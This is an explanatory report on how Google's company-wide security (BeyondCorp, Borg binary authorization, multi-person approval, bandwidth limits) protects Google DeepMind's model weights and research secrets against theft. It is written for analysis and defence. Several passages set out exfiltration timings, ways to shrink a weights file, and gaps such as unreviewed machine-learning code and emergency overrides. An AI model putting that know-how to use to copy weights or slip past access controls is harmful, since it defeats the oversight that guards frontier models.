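# How far Google's corporate security protects Google DeepMind's frontier models and research

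## What does Google DeepMind have to protect, and from whom?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its in-house AI research group. The laboratory trains Gemini on Google's own machines, and Google serves the finished models to the public from its own data centers. Other parts of Google have spent well over a decade securing those data centers, mostly to protect products such as Gmail, Search and Google Cloud (the business that rents Google's computers to other companies). Google DeepMind therefore gets much of its security from the rest of Google, whereas a young AI company has to build or buy its own. How well that security suits the laboratory depends on what a thief would want to steal and who the thief is.

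### Weights, research secrets and user data

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, devoted its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to this asset because a thief who copies the weights file gets the product of the computing power, data and engineering behind the model. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, one of the first Gemini models, which a thief would not have to pay.

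Research secrets are the unpublished training methods, code, experimental results and chip designs that go into building the next model. They are in code repositories, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The files that the engineer Linwei Ding copied from Google were research secrets about its AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights.

User data covers the mail, documents and photographs that people keep with Google, and now what they type to Gemini. Its loss harms those people directly, but it does not give anyone a frontier model (one at or near the limit of what current AI can do). User data also needs a different kind of defence from model weights. Gmail users have to be able to read their mail from any device in any country, so much of the work is telling them from impostors. No customer needs to read a weights file. RAND observes that even inside a laboratory, most uses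 of a model do not require free access to the full weights, and a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in front of them.

### Why stolen weights matter more than access to the product

When someone uses Gemini through an app, the model runs on Google's machines. Google can train it to refuse some requests, filter both requests and answers, keep records, and close abusers' accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware, where Google can't filter or record its use, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this as a reason for guarding weights in particular, since access to them "allows removal of most safeguards".

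That is Google's own statement, but outsiders can check it because some developers publish their weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". The same should be true of stolen weights, since in both cases the holder controls the file and the hardware.

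To run the stolen model, the thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Neither would delay a well-funded group for long. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time, and RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

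Some of a model's abilities can also be copied through its answers. In model extraction, or a distillation attack, someone collects large numbers of answers and trains another model to imitate them. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the imitation can acquire the abilities without the restraints, so a model that learns cybersecurity skills from another may help with attacks that the original would have refused. Securing the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker gets the answers as a customer. Theft of the weights is still the worse loss, because a distillation attacker also has to pay for training and ends up with an imitation.

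### How long would a theft take?

The size of model weights helps the defender, because large files take longer to copy out. Google does not publish the size of Gemini, but a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the defender capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, the thief would need about 185 days.

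A thief could shorten the copy by first rounding each number to half a byte. This would cut the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and reduce the 44 hours to 11. Eleven hours of unusual traffic is still long enough for an alarm to sound and a person to act on it, but 27 minutes may not be.

RAND likewise reasons that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. But the experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about capping outgoing data. Some said a cap is extremely useful and barely disrupts legitimate work, while others said it fails to stop theft and severely harms that work. A cap has to leave room for the large amount of data a model sends out when it answers the public. At least one developer has found some form of cap practical. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic,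 the developer of Claude, describes limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic enforces these limits in the network, which is weaker than the hardware enforcement RAND asks for at its higher security levels.

None of this works for ideas. A training method may fit on one page, and a page of text is about 3 kilobytes, which takes 24 milliseconds to send over even the 1-megabit connection. Someone could also memorise it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on research secrets, gives the attention mechanism as an example. Attention is the core of the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most of today's language models use. Experts at the report's workshop thought that an idea of that kind could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

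Such ideas are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Rival laboratories and the states behind them therefore have the most reason to steal research secrets, whereas a criminal group could use stolen weights with some rented hardware.

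### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker class | Effort behind one operation | Level meant to withstand it | One measure at that level |
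| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | A second proof of identity, besides the password, for every account with sensitive access |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with real access | SL3 | Authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
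| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The jump from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the budgets suggest. An OC4 attacker can intercept communications and operate under legal cover, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A company as visible as Google has to expect some of them. RAND also lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

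RAND put disgruntled researchers and criminal syndicates in the same class, OC3, because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google's own standard for frontier models takes SL2 as its base and adds measures against insiders.

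RAND was fairly hopeful about how soon developers could reach the lower part of the scale. It listed urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and running programs to detect insider threats. It judged that a developer could put most of these in place within about a year if it gave them priority, though no frontier developer had fully done so in 2024. RAND thought SL5, the top of the scale, was out of reach because nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. It estimated that the missing defences might take about five years to develop and install, which points to about 2029. It also expected that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community.

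Those judgments average over disagreement among RAND's experts. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some maintained that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others maintained that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

There is little public evidence of how secure frontier AI companies are now. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. That report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is based on an inspection of Google. RAND says its levels are not a compliance regime, so claiming one does not mean a company has passed a test. Designs for SL5 now exist, though they do not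 show that any laboratory has built to that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings for running finished models behind one-way data links, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has reached a first revision.

All these levels describe the protection of weights. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate five-level scale, whose upper levels intrude much further into working life. The fourth includes strict rules on foreign travel and searches on leaving secure workspaces, and the fifth includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. They found that even amateurs can use several routes to research secrets, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. A laboratory could reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its ideas, so a promise to protect weights is little evidence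 that the research is safe.

### When does a control built for Gmail or Google Cloud protect Gemini?

The defences Google DeepMind inherits from Google protect these assets to different degrees. Protection is direct when a thief must defeat the control itself to get the weights, as with a rule about which employees and programs may open the file. It is shared when the control guards machines that Gemini uses along with other services. For instance, a check that a server starts only with approved software protects the weights on that server as much as it protects a customer's email, but it will not stop an employee who already has permission to read the weights. Other controls, such as a filter that keeps fraudulent messages out of customers' inboxes, do not protect the weights, however well they work.

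Strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. RAND warns, for example, that extra spending against malicious code does not close a gap in physical security or in the handling of bribed staff. The size of Google's security operation therefore does not show how safe Gemini is. Each part of that operation matters here only if an attacker who wanted Gemini's weights, or the methods behind them, would encounter it.

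## Who secures Google DeepMind, and what is known of the staff and spending?

Google DeepMind has its own security staff, but the rest of Google provides most of the protection for its computers. Google's central security engineers build protections for the whole company, and another organization secures Google Cloud and the data-center systems it runs on. DeepMind's security staff concentrate on attacks specific to AI models, such as copying a model through its answers. This account is based on biographies, interviews and job advertisements, so it has gaps.

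| Organization | Leader named in public | What it works on | Bearing on theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy, Safety and Security Engineering | Royal Hansen, until at least February 2026 | Protections for all of Google | Shared: Gemini uses them along with other products |
| Google Cloud's security organization | Chris Betz | Google Cloud and its underlying infrastructure | Shared, where Gemini uses that infrastructure |
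| DeepMind's security and privacy staff | John "Four" Flynn, appointed May 2024 | Attacks on models and AI agents | Direct against distillation; less clear for weights |
| AI responsibility team, in Google's global affairs organization since September 2026 | None | Tests of what models can do | Indirect at most |

### The security staff who serve all of Google

In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that he was Google's vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering. Google's (2025) biography of him for the same hearing calls his team the company's "central engineering function" for online safety, but says he led it "most recently", which suggests he may have moved on. Two months later, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hansen, 2026) still gave his old title, so it is unclear who runs the group in late 2026. Michael Sinno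 directs Google's Detection and Response group, which looks for intruders and deals with them.

Google Cloud has its own chief information security officer (CISO). Chris Betz, a former CISO of Amazon Web Services, joined Google in 2025 and took the post in mid-2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*, he says he is responsible for the security of Google Cloud "and its underlying infrastructure" and also spends time advising customers. He still held the post in November, when Zorz (2026) interviewed him for *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*.

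The clearest hint that Gemini shares these defences with older products comes from a profile of a former Google executive. According to *Mayank Upadhyay*, published by his present employer, Snowflake, Upadhyay spent 21 years at Google and secured the internal infrastructure behind Gmail, Search and Gemini. That suggests one set of engineers protected all three. But it is unclear from public descriptions whether Hansen's old group, Betz's organization or DeepMind would be responsible for noticing if someone were copying Gemini's weights out of a data center.

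Google's leaders rarely discuss that kind of theft in public. Hansen's written testimony has a section on how Google secures its own AI, which mostly covers general principles and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. He did not mention model weights or their theft. His February 2026 article does not include model theft among the four risks to AI systems it lists, which are loss of control, the supply chain, corrupted data, and malicious inputs and outputs.

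Google's central security staff, who are outside DeepMind, do work on preventing the theft of model weights, however. In 2025 the company's main security team advertised for a *Staff Security Engineer, AI Vulnerability Research* to find flaws in Google's core AI infrastructure and research "model exfiltration vectors", meaning ways to steal a model. Google also advertised that year for a *Senior Security Engineer, AI Systems Security*, whose work with DeepMind's engineers includes isolating programs from one another and strengthening access controls.

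### What DeepMind staffs for itself

DeepMind has had its own security chief for years. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* reports the appointment of Ben Laurie, a veteran Google engineer, some time after Google bought the laboratory. A later chief, Vijay Bolina, was building a team of researchers and engineers to work on safety, abuse, security and privacy in future AI systems, according to SANS's *Vijay Bolina*. Flynn became vice president of security in May 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* reports that he had managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, then held senior security posts at Facebook, Uber and Amazon. He named attacks by elite state hackers, extortion and theft of intellectual property as continuing threats, but did not describe how his staff guard against theft.

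Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher, also represents this work in public. In October 2026, she and Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety, presented Google's approach to safety and security for its newest model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The byline doesn't show whether Popa reports to Flynn or has any say over access to the weights.

The job advertisements are more specific about how Google DeepMind and Google divide security work. Google DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* (2026) describes a unit that attacks DeepMind's own AI agents (models that can use tools and act for a user) to find their weaknesses. The unit relies on Google Core, the division that builds systems shared across the company, for "foundational system-level protections", while its own staff work only on the model and the agent. In July, Google's *Senior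 Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) again placed this unit inside DeepMind Security.

DeepMind also employs people to stop model extraction. Google DeepMind's job posting *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense* is for researchers who would detect unauthorized distillation of Gemini and make the models harder to imitate. The laboratory would prefer candidates who hold or have held a US security clearance. Google DeepMind's *Senior Technical Program Manager* posting is for a manager who would turn that research into working defences. This work makes sense inside the laboratory because the defences may require changes to the model or its answers, and the people making those changes have to judge how much they harm the model's usefulness.

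Two other Google job postings mention security, but neither job would stop an employee from copying a model's weights. The *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* would protect agents from prompt injection, and the *AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind* would keep customers from using models for cyberattacks. A third posting, *Senior Security Engineer, AI/ML, National Security, Public Sector*, lists protecting model weights, but that engineer would serve government customers, so the posting is poor evidence of how Google protects its main copies of Gemini.

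DeepMind once did more of the general security work itself, or at least planned to. *Security Engineer, Global Security*, an older advertisement for an early member of its security team, includes building tools and infrastructure to protect DeepMind's data and technical systems. The 2026 advertisement for the red team assigns that kind of work to Google. The change may be real, but the red team is only one unit, and some of Flynn's other staff may still do infrastructure work. An advertisement also can't show whether anyone filled the job.

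It is easier to trace who approves a model's launch than who would be in charge if one were stolen. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term questions, including technical security, but does not run the defences. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.)

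### The responsibility team that left DeepMind

In August 2026, Google decided to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles its lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the decision after reviewing the internal email that announced it. According to Shopifreaks' summary of her report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building.

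DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganization to early September and also reports a concern that the team would be less able to identify "cybersecurity threats in new models". Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports similar fears. These accounts all appear to derive from the Journal's reporting, so they are not separate confirmations.

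None of this makes the team part of DeepMind's protection against theft. Testing a model for cybersecurity threats usually means checking whether it could help its user break into computers, which is different from controlling who can copy its weights. Some related work is closer to security. Google DeepMind's *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* describes a program that probes models for severe risks and vulnerabilities, and the engineers in Google's *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* would defend models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. It isn't clear that the people in either program moved, and neither program protects weights.

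The team may still affect the protection of weights indirectly. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models, uses tests of dangerous abilities to judge when a model needs stronger protection. If the move means that testers learn less about a new model, or learn it later, Google could be slower to recognize that the model's weights need a higher level of security. No report has shown this happening. Google once argued for keeping such staff close to model development. In *Building for our AI future*, from 2024, it said it was moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to put them nearer "to where the models are built and scaled".

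### What the public money figures cover

Google and Alphabet have attached some very large sums to cybersecurity.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $10 billion over five years | Pledged August 2021 | Cybersecurity broadly, including software that other organizations use |
| About $5.4 billion | Agreed March 2022, completed September 2022 | Purchase of Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions |
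| $32 billion | Agreed March 2025 | Purchase of Wiz, a company that sells security for cloud systems |
| £826 million | 2020 | Turnover of DeepMind's main UK company, largely from services to the rest of Alphabet |

The 2021 pledge averages at least $2 billion a year, but it was not specific to Google DeepMind. Google made it after a White House meeting on national cybersecurity, and its stated purposes included securing open-source software and the supply chain that other organizations depend on. Some of the money may have improved systems that Gemini uses, but the total doesn't show how much.

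An acquisition price is even less informative about internal defence, because the money goes to the company's former shareholders and the price depends on what they will accept for its customers and expected profits. In 2024 Wiz rejected an offer of $23 billion, as Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* reports. Google then agreed to pay $9 billion more, but the increase is not evidence that Gemini became safer. Wiz also still sells its product to companies that use Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, so much of what Google bought protects other companies' systems.

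Google can use its acquisitions to protect itself. Its engineers can run Wiz's software on Google's own systems, and Mandiant's investigators learn about attackers who might target Google next. Techzine reports that Mandiant based its 2026 annual survey of attacks on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, which is a year's work for about 280 people at 1,800 hours each. This is one of the few public figures on how much work any of Google's security staff do, but it describes a service that Mandiant sells to clients.

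Company filings don't show how much is spent on securing DeepMind. Since December 2023, US rules have required companies such as Alphabet to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk and how the board oversees it. The rules don't require a security budget, and Alphabet's cybersecurity section doesn't give one. DeepMind's UK accounts cover a legal entity, but many of the laboratory's staff work in the United States and much of its protection comes from other parts of Google. Protection that Google provides across the whole company might not appear as a separate cost in those accounts.

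There is no public count of the people who guard Google DeepMind's model weights. Headcounts, like budgets, are rarely published. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, but that figure covers the whole company. The responsibility team is one of the few teams with a reported size, at 90 people, but it doesn't guard the weights.

The advertised base salary for a senior engineer on the Agentic Red Team is $174,000 to $253,000, plus bonus and shares. A hundred engineers at that rate would cost $17 million to $25 million a year in base pay, less than a thousandth of the price of Wiz. Security costs more than salaries, but Alphabet could clearly afford a large team devoted to DeepMind. If DeepMind has too few defenders, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of suitable people, a reluctance to slow down research, or other demands on the defenders' time than a lack of money.

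### Does a large parent make the laboratory safer?

The argument that Google's size helps its security rests mainly on fixed costs. A security chip or a system that checks every login costs about as much to develop for one product as for a hundred. Google can spread that cost over Search, Gmail and Cloud, which a young AI company can't do. Hansen made a version of this argument to Congress, saying that common controls let Google extend its best protections to all its AI applications cheaply. Google's defenders have also had plenty of practice against capable attackers, because state hackers have reasons to attack Gmail whether or not they care about Gemini.

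The same testimony also contains the main objection, which Hansen called the "Defender's Dilemma". Defenders have to stop every attack, across systems that keep getting more complex, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Google has far more employees to trick or bribe than a small laboratory does, and many more old programs that might contain a flaw. If a hundred products share a login system, a flaw in that system also exposes all of them.

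The risk from the extra employees depends on what they can access. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them or of losing control of their account to a thief. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 1% a year when 100 people have that access and about 18% when 2,000 do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Alphabet's total workforce is a poor measure of the danger. An employee in the advertising business adds little risk if their account provides no route to the weights. A large company that restricts access severely could be safer than a start-up where half the staff can copy the weights.

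Competing priorities are harder to fix with engineering. Betz has to look after cloud customers as well as Google's own infrastructure, and DeepMind is under pressure to release models quickly. In August 2026, Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Demis Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over its leadership, and said the company needed to accelerate its AI work. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's own advertisements say the Agentic Red Team exists to close a gap in which new abilities "outpace traditional security reviews". That gap concerns the behavior of agents, but a laboratory in a hurry may also resist controls that make the weights slower to use.

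Google's size probably helps DeepMind protect its weights from outsiders, since the shared defences are expensive to build and few people should need to read the weights. It helps less with research secrets, because many more people across the company need those to do their jobs. The files that Linwei Ding took, for example, were about chips and supercomputers, which teams outside DeepMind help to design and run. Even if Flynn's staff secured every system in the laboratory, they would have no control over copies held by teams elsewhere in Google.

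## How does Google control which employees and programs can reach model weights?

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate systems that became known as Operation Aurora. Google now credits the attack with changing how it decides who can access what. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attack came from China, had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and had resulted in the theft of Google intellectual property, which Google didn't identify. The intruders also wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they seem to have got into only two, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created.

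In *Google's New Approach*, written the next day for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, Villeneuve (2010) called the Chinese government's role unclear. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described Aurora as an attack attributed to that government. He said Google had built high walls around its network, but intruders who got past them "had wide internal access". According to Walker, Google launched BeyondCorp, its present system for controlling employees' access, in response.

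*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019), written by engineers who worked on the project, gives a broader explanation and doesn't mention Aurora. It says that by 2011 more employees were working outside the office, that contractors inside it needed only a few internal systems, and that people regularly brought compromised laptops and phones onto the trusted network. The two accounts are compatible, since Aurora was an extreme example of why it is dangerous to trust whatever is already inside the network. But BeyondCorp was also meant to make remote work easier, which probably helped it survive the several years Google needed to get most of the basics working.

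*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), the first paper on the system, described a plan to remove Google's privileged internal network and move the company's applications to the internet. Employees would then get no more access in a Google office than in a café.

### What happens when an employee opens an internal application

When an employee opens an internal application, such as a code browser or a page that lists training runs, the request goes first to the Access Proxy, a group of servers between Google's staff and its internal applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy has to identify both the person and the device.

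The proxy identifies the person through Google's central login service. Google Cloud says in an overview of its infrastructure security that employees must use a physical security key as well as a password, and that the key has replaced one-time codes. An employee can be tricked into typing a code into a fake login page, but a security key's response is valid only for the real site.

The device identifies itself with a certificate, a digital credential tied to a secret that the device holds. If the device keeps that secret in secure hardware, an attacker can't copy it to another machine. Google (2019) says it at first gave certificates only to trusted devices, which made the access decision simple. In the later design, a certificate only identifies the device, and Google decides separately how far to trust it.

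That decision depends on an inventory. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a database that drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day, including security scans, installed software and missing updates. If the same certificate turned up on a second machine, the system detected that the other details didn't match and lowered its trust.

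A program called the Trust Inferer uses this record to give each device a trust tier. A laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software and the latest security updates to qualify for a high tier. If it missed some minor updates, it could drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications. If its antivirus software reported an infection, it might reach only the services that could repair it. Google could block a stolen laptop altogether. New restrictions usually took effect less than a second after a device's tier changed.

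Every application has a minimum tier, and the proxy blocks any device below it. The proxy also enforces company-wide rules, such as one that stops low-tier devices from submitting source code. It then passes permitted requests to the application, which can apply narrower rules, such as which employees may edit a particular document. Cittadini and colleagues preferred this division because the proxy can't account for the details of every application. The proxy records the user and device behind each request so investigators can reconstruct what an account did. When Google revokes an employee's access, the proxy denies all of that person's requests under one of the first rules it applies.

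These details are a decade old, but Schiffman and Ghali (2025), in *How Google Does It*, say that being inside the corporate network still gives no privileges. Google Cloud's overview, last updated in June 2024, adds that employees can reach internal applications only from managed devices and from "expected networks and geographic locations". The two statements are most likely compatible because an unusual location can count against a request, but a familiar one isn't enough to approve it.

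The system depends on people classifying applications correctly. According to SecurityWeek, Google wanted the owners of each service to choose its trust tier, because new services appear all the time. If a research team set the tier too low for a page of unpublished results, the page would still work but would be less protected. eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls* reports that Google also redefined job roles to settle which jobs needed which information, such as source code.

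BeyondCorp is probably the most important access control for Google DeepMind's research secrets, because employees read code, documents and experimental results through internal applications. It protects the weights less directly, since getting through the Access Proxy doesn't automatically give an employee permission to open files in a data center.

### Which programs can read a file in a data center?

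Google trains and runs Gemini in its production environment, the data-center systems behind all its services. Programs rather than people normally read the files there, so to protect the weights, Google has to control which programs can read them and who can start or change those programs.

Each program runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a service rather than a person. The program receives cryptographic credentials, which it uses to prove its identity whenever it contacts another service. The owner of a service can list which other services may contact it. If the storage system holding Gemini's weights accepted requests only from the programs that train and serve the model, a program that converts YouTube videos could not read the weights, even on the same network. The machine running a program must also pass a startup software check that relies on Google's Titan security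 chip.

Google also encrypts stored data and data in transit, but this protects the weights only against some kinds of theft. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but it doesn't stop a program that has permission to read the file, because the storage system decrypts the file for that program. For data in transit, Google Cloud mentions an exemption for some high-performance work whose traffic stays within a data center's physical security. Training a large model is high-performance work that moves enormous amounts of data between machines, but Google doesn't say whether Gemini's training uses the exemption. If it does, an attacker would still need to tap the network inside a guarded building.

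Google's system for assigning programs to machines is called Borg. It runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google checks a program before Borg runs it:

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code.
2. An isolated system builds the program and signs a record of the source code that went into it.
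3. An employee responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program under that service's identity.
4. Borg compares the program and its settings with the service's policy, and issues credentials only if they comply.

Without the credentials, the program can't prove that it belongs to the service. An employee who wanted to use a program to copy the weights out of Google would therefore need to get a colleague to approve its code or find an already approved program that could do it. Google also keeps the source code for at least 18 months, which gives investigators evidence after a theft.

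Google requires the check for service identities with access to user data "and any other sensitive information". That presumably includes the weights of its best model, though Google doesn't mention them. Services without access to sensitive data can use a looser policy or turn the check off, and others can get an approved exception in rare cases. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, and the system then notifies the service's owners and Google's central security team.

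Another exception matters more to an AI laboratory. Google Cloud says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses "alternative controls" instead. Researchers may change an experiment many times a day, and waiting for a reviewer each time would slow them down considerably. But some of that experimental code needs to read the weights. Google doesn't describe the alternative controls, so it is hard to judge how strong they are. Google could let unreviewed code read a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) while preventing it from sending data anywhere else, which would be a strong control. The controls could also consist mostly of records that someone examines later.

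Google also separates programs by how much it trusts them. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes four classes, separated so that an attacker who takes over a weakly protected program can't easily reach a sensitive one on the same machine.

| Class | Programs in it | Where they run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundational | Those critical to the security of all of Google, such as the login system | Dedicated machines |
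| Sensitive | Those that could cause widespread outages or that handle sensitive data about a product | Production machines |
| Hardened | Supporting programs that Google has reviewed or confined | Production or development machines |
| Unhardened | All others, including untrusted code | Development machines |

The programs that serve Gemini handle users' conversations, so they should belong in the sensitive class. It is less clear where research experiments belong. Google Cloud acknowledges that one unhardened program might compromise another on development machines, but says the damage would be limited to those machines. That limit would protect the weights only if no copy of them is on those machines.

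### How Google keeps one engineer from acting alone

Engineers still have to repair and update these systems. On Borg, they can do this through a production role, which is an identity that owns data and can run programs. A member of the role can read, change or delete everything the role owns. A permanent member of a role that owned Gemini's weights could therefore copy them at any time.

Google limits access with a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe. An engineer can be eligible for a role without belonging to it permanently, and ask for membership when necessary. The engineer has to give a reason and get another authorized person's approval, and the membership usually expires within a day. For most work, the engineer can avoid joining the role by using a safe proxy, a tool that runs a fixed set of commands on the engineer's behalf. The tool might show how much memory a program is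 using without approval, but require a second person's approval before it reads or deletes data.

Google has also removed most employees' direct command-line access to production machines. A few teams that work on the lowest layers of the system keep it but need someone else's approval to use it. The only exception is a failure that locks Google out of its own systems. Google keeps special keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything an engineer does with them.

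In a book on secure and reliable systems, Google says that removing direct human access also reduces outages, since people make mistakes when they type commands into live systems. This second purpose makes the rules easier to sustain, because a team with a late project could more easily argue against a control that existed only to catch rare thieves.

Google can require a colleague's approval before anyone copies the weights, but how much this helps depends on whether the approver understands the request and feels free to refuse it. In the earlier invented case, 2,000 people can copy the weights, and the chance of at least one theft a year is about 18%. If each of them needs a colleague's approval, and colleagues refuse 95% of malicious requests, the chance falls to about 1%. If colleagues approve almost everything without looking, and refuse only 20% of malicious requests, the chance is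 still about 15%.

Google doesn't apply the strongest version of these rules everywhere. It says nobody can access foundational services alone, even in an emergency, apart from the lockout exception. Many other services also use the highest settings, including Borg and Spanner, one of Google's main databases. But individual services "might require additional time" to adopt the latest controls, and Google doesn't say how fully the systems that store Gemini's weights have adopted them.

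### Signing models and recording where they came from

A digital signature on a model shows who produced the file and whether anyone has changed it since. If an attacker replaced Gemini's weights with a version trained to behave badly in certain situations, a serving program that checked the signature before loading the file would reject the replacement. Signing doesn't hide the weights, however, so a stolen copy would work as well as the original.

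Google has developed most of this work for ordinary software. Its build process creates a signed record that lets engineers trace a program back to its source code, and Google has published the main ideas as a specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Google's engineers have also helped develop open-source software for signing AI models, but that isn't evidence that Google signs every internal checkpoint of Gemini.

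*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, presents Google's general recommendations on AI security. One is that developers should be able to verify the integrity of all the data, models and code they use to produce a model. For Google's own part in this, the guide cites the company's secure software development process. It doesn't cover whether that process treats a checkpoint like a program, with a signed record of the code, data and earlier checkpoint used to produce it.

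Records of origin can help prevent theft by helping a company keep track of its models. Curry and Beanish list an inventory of models among the defences against exfiltration, because a company can't restrict access to copies it has lost track of. A large training run may save many checkpoints, and researchers may make further versions for their experiments. An old checkpoint in a forgotten folder could be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, and fewer people would notice if someone copied it.

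### A researcher asks for a checkpoint

Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher wants to know whether a new checkpoint is better at mathematics than the last one. Google hasn't published how it handles such requests, so this example applies its general rules.

The researcher logs in with a password and security key. The Access Proxy recognizes the laptop from its certificate, confirms that its trust tier is high enough, and passes the request to an internal application for testing models. That application checks whether the researcher works on this project. If so, it submits a test program to Borg to run under a service identity that can read the checkpoint. Borg checks that the program matches approved code, the storage system checks the identity, and the test runs. The researcher gets back a table of scores. The weights never reach the laptop, and the researcher personally has no permission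 to read them.

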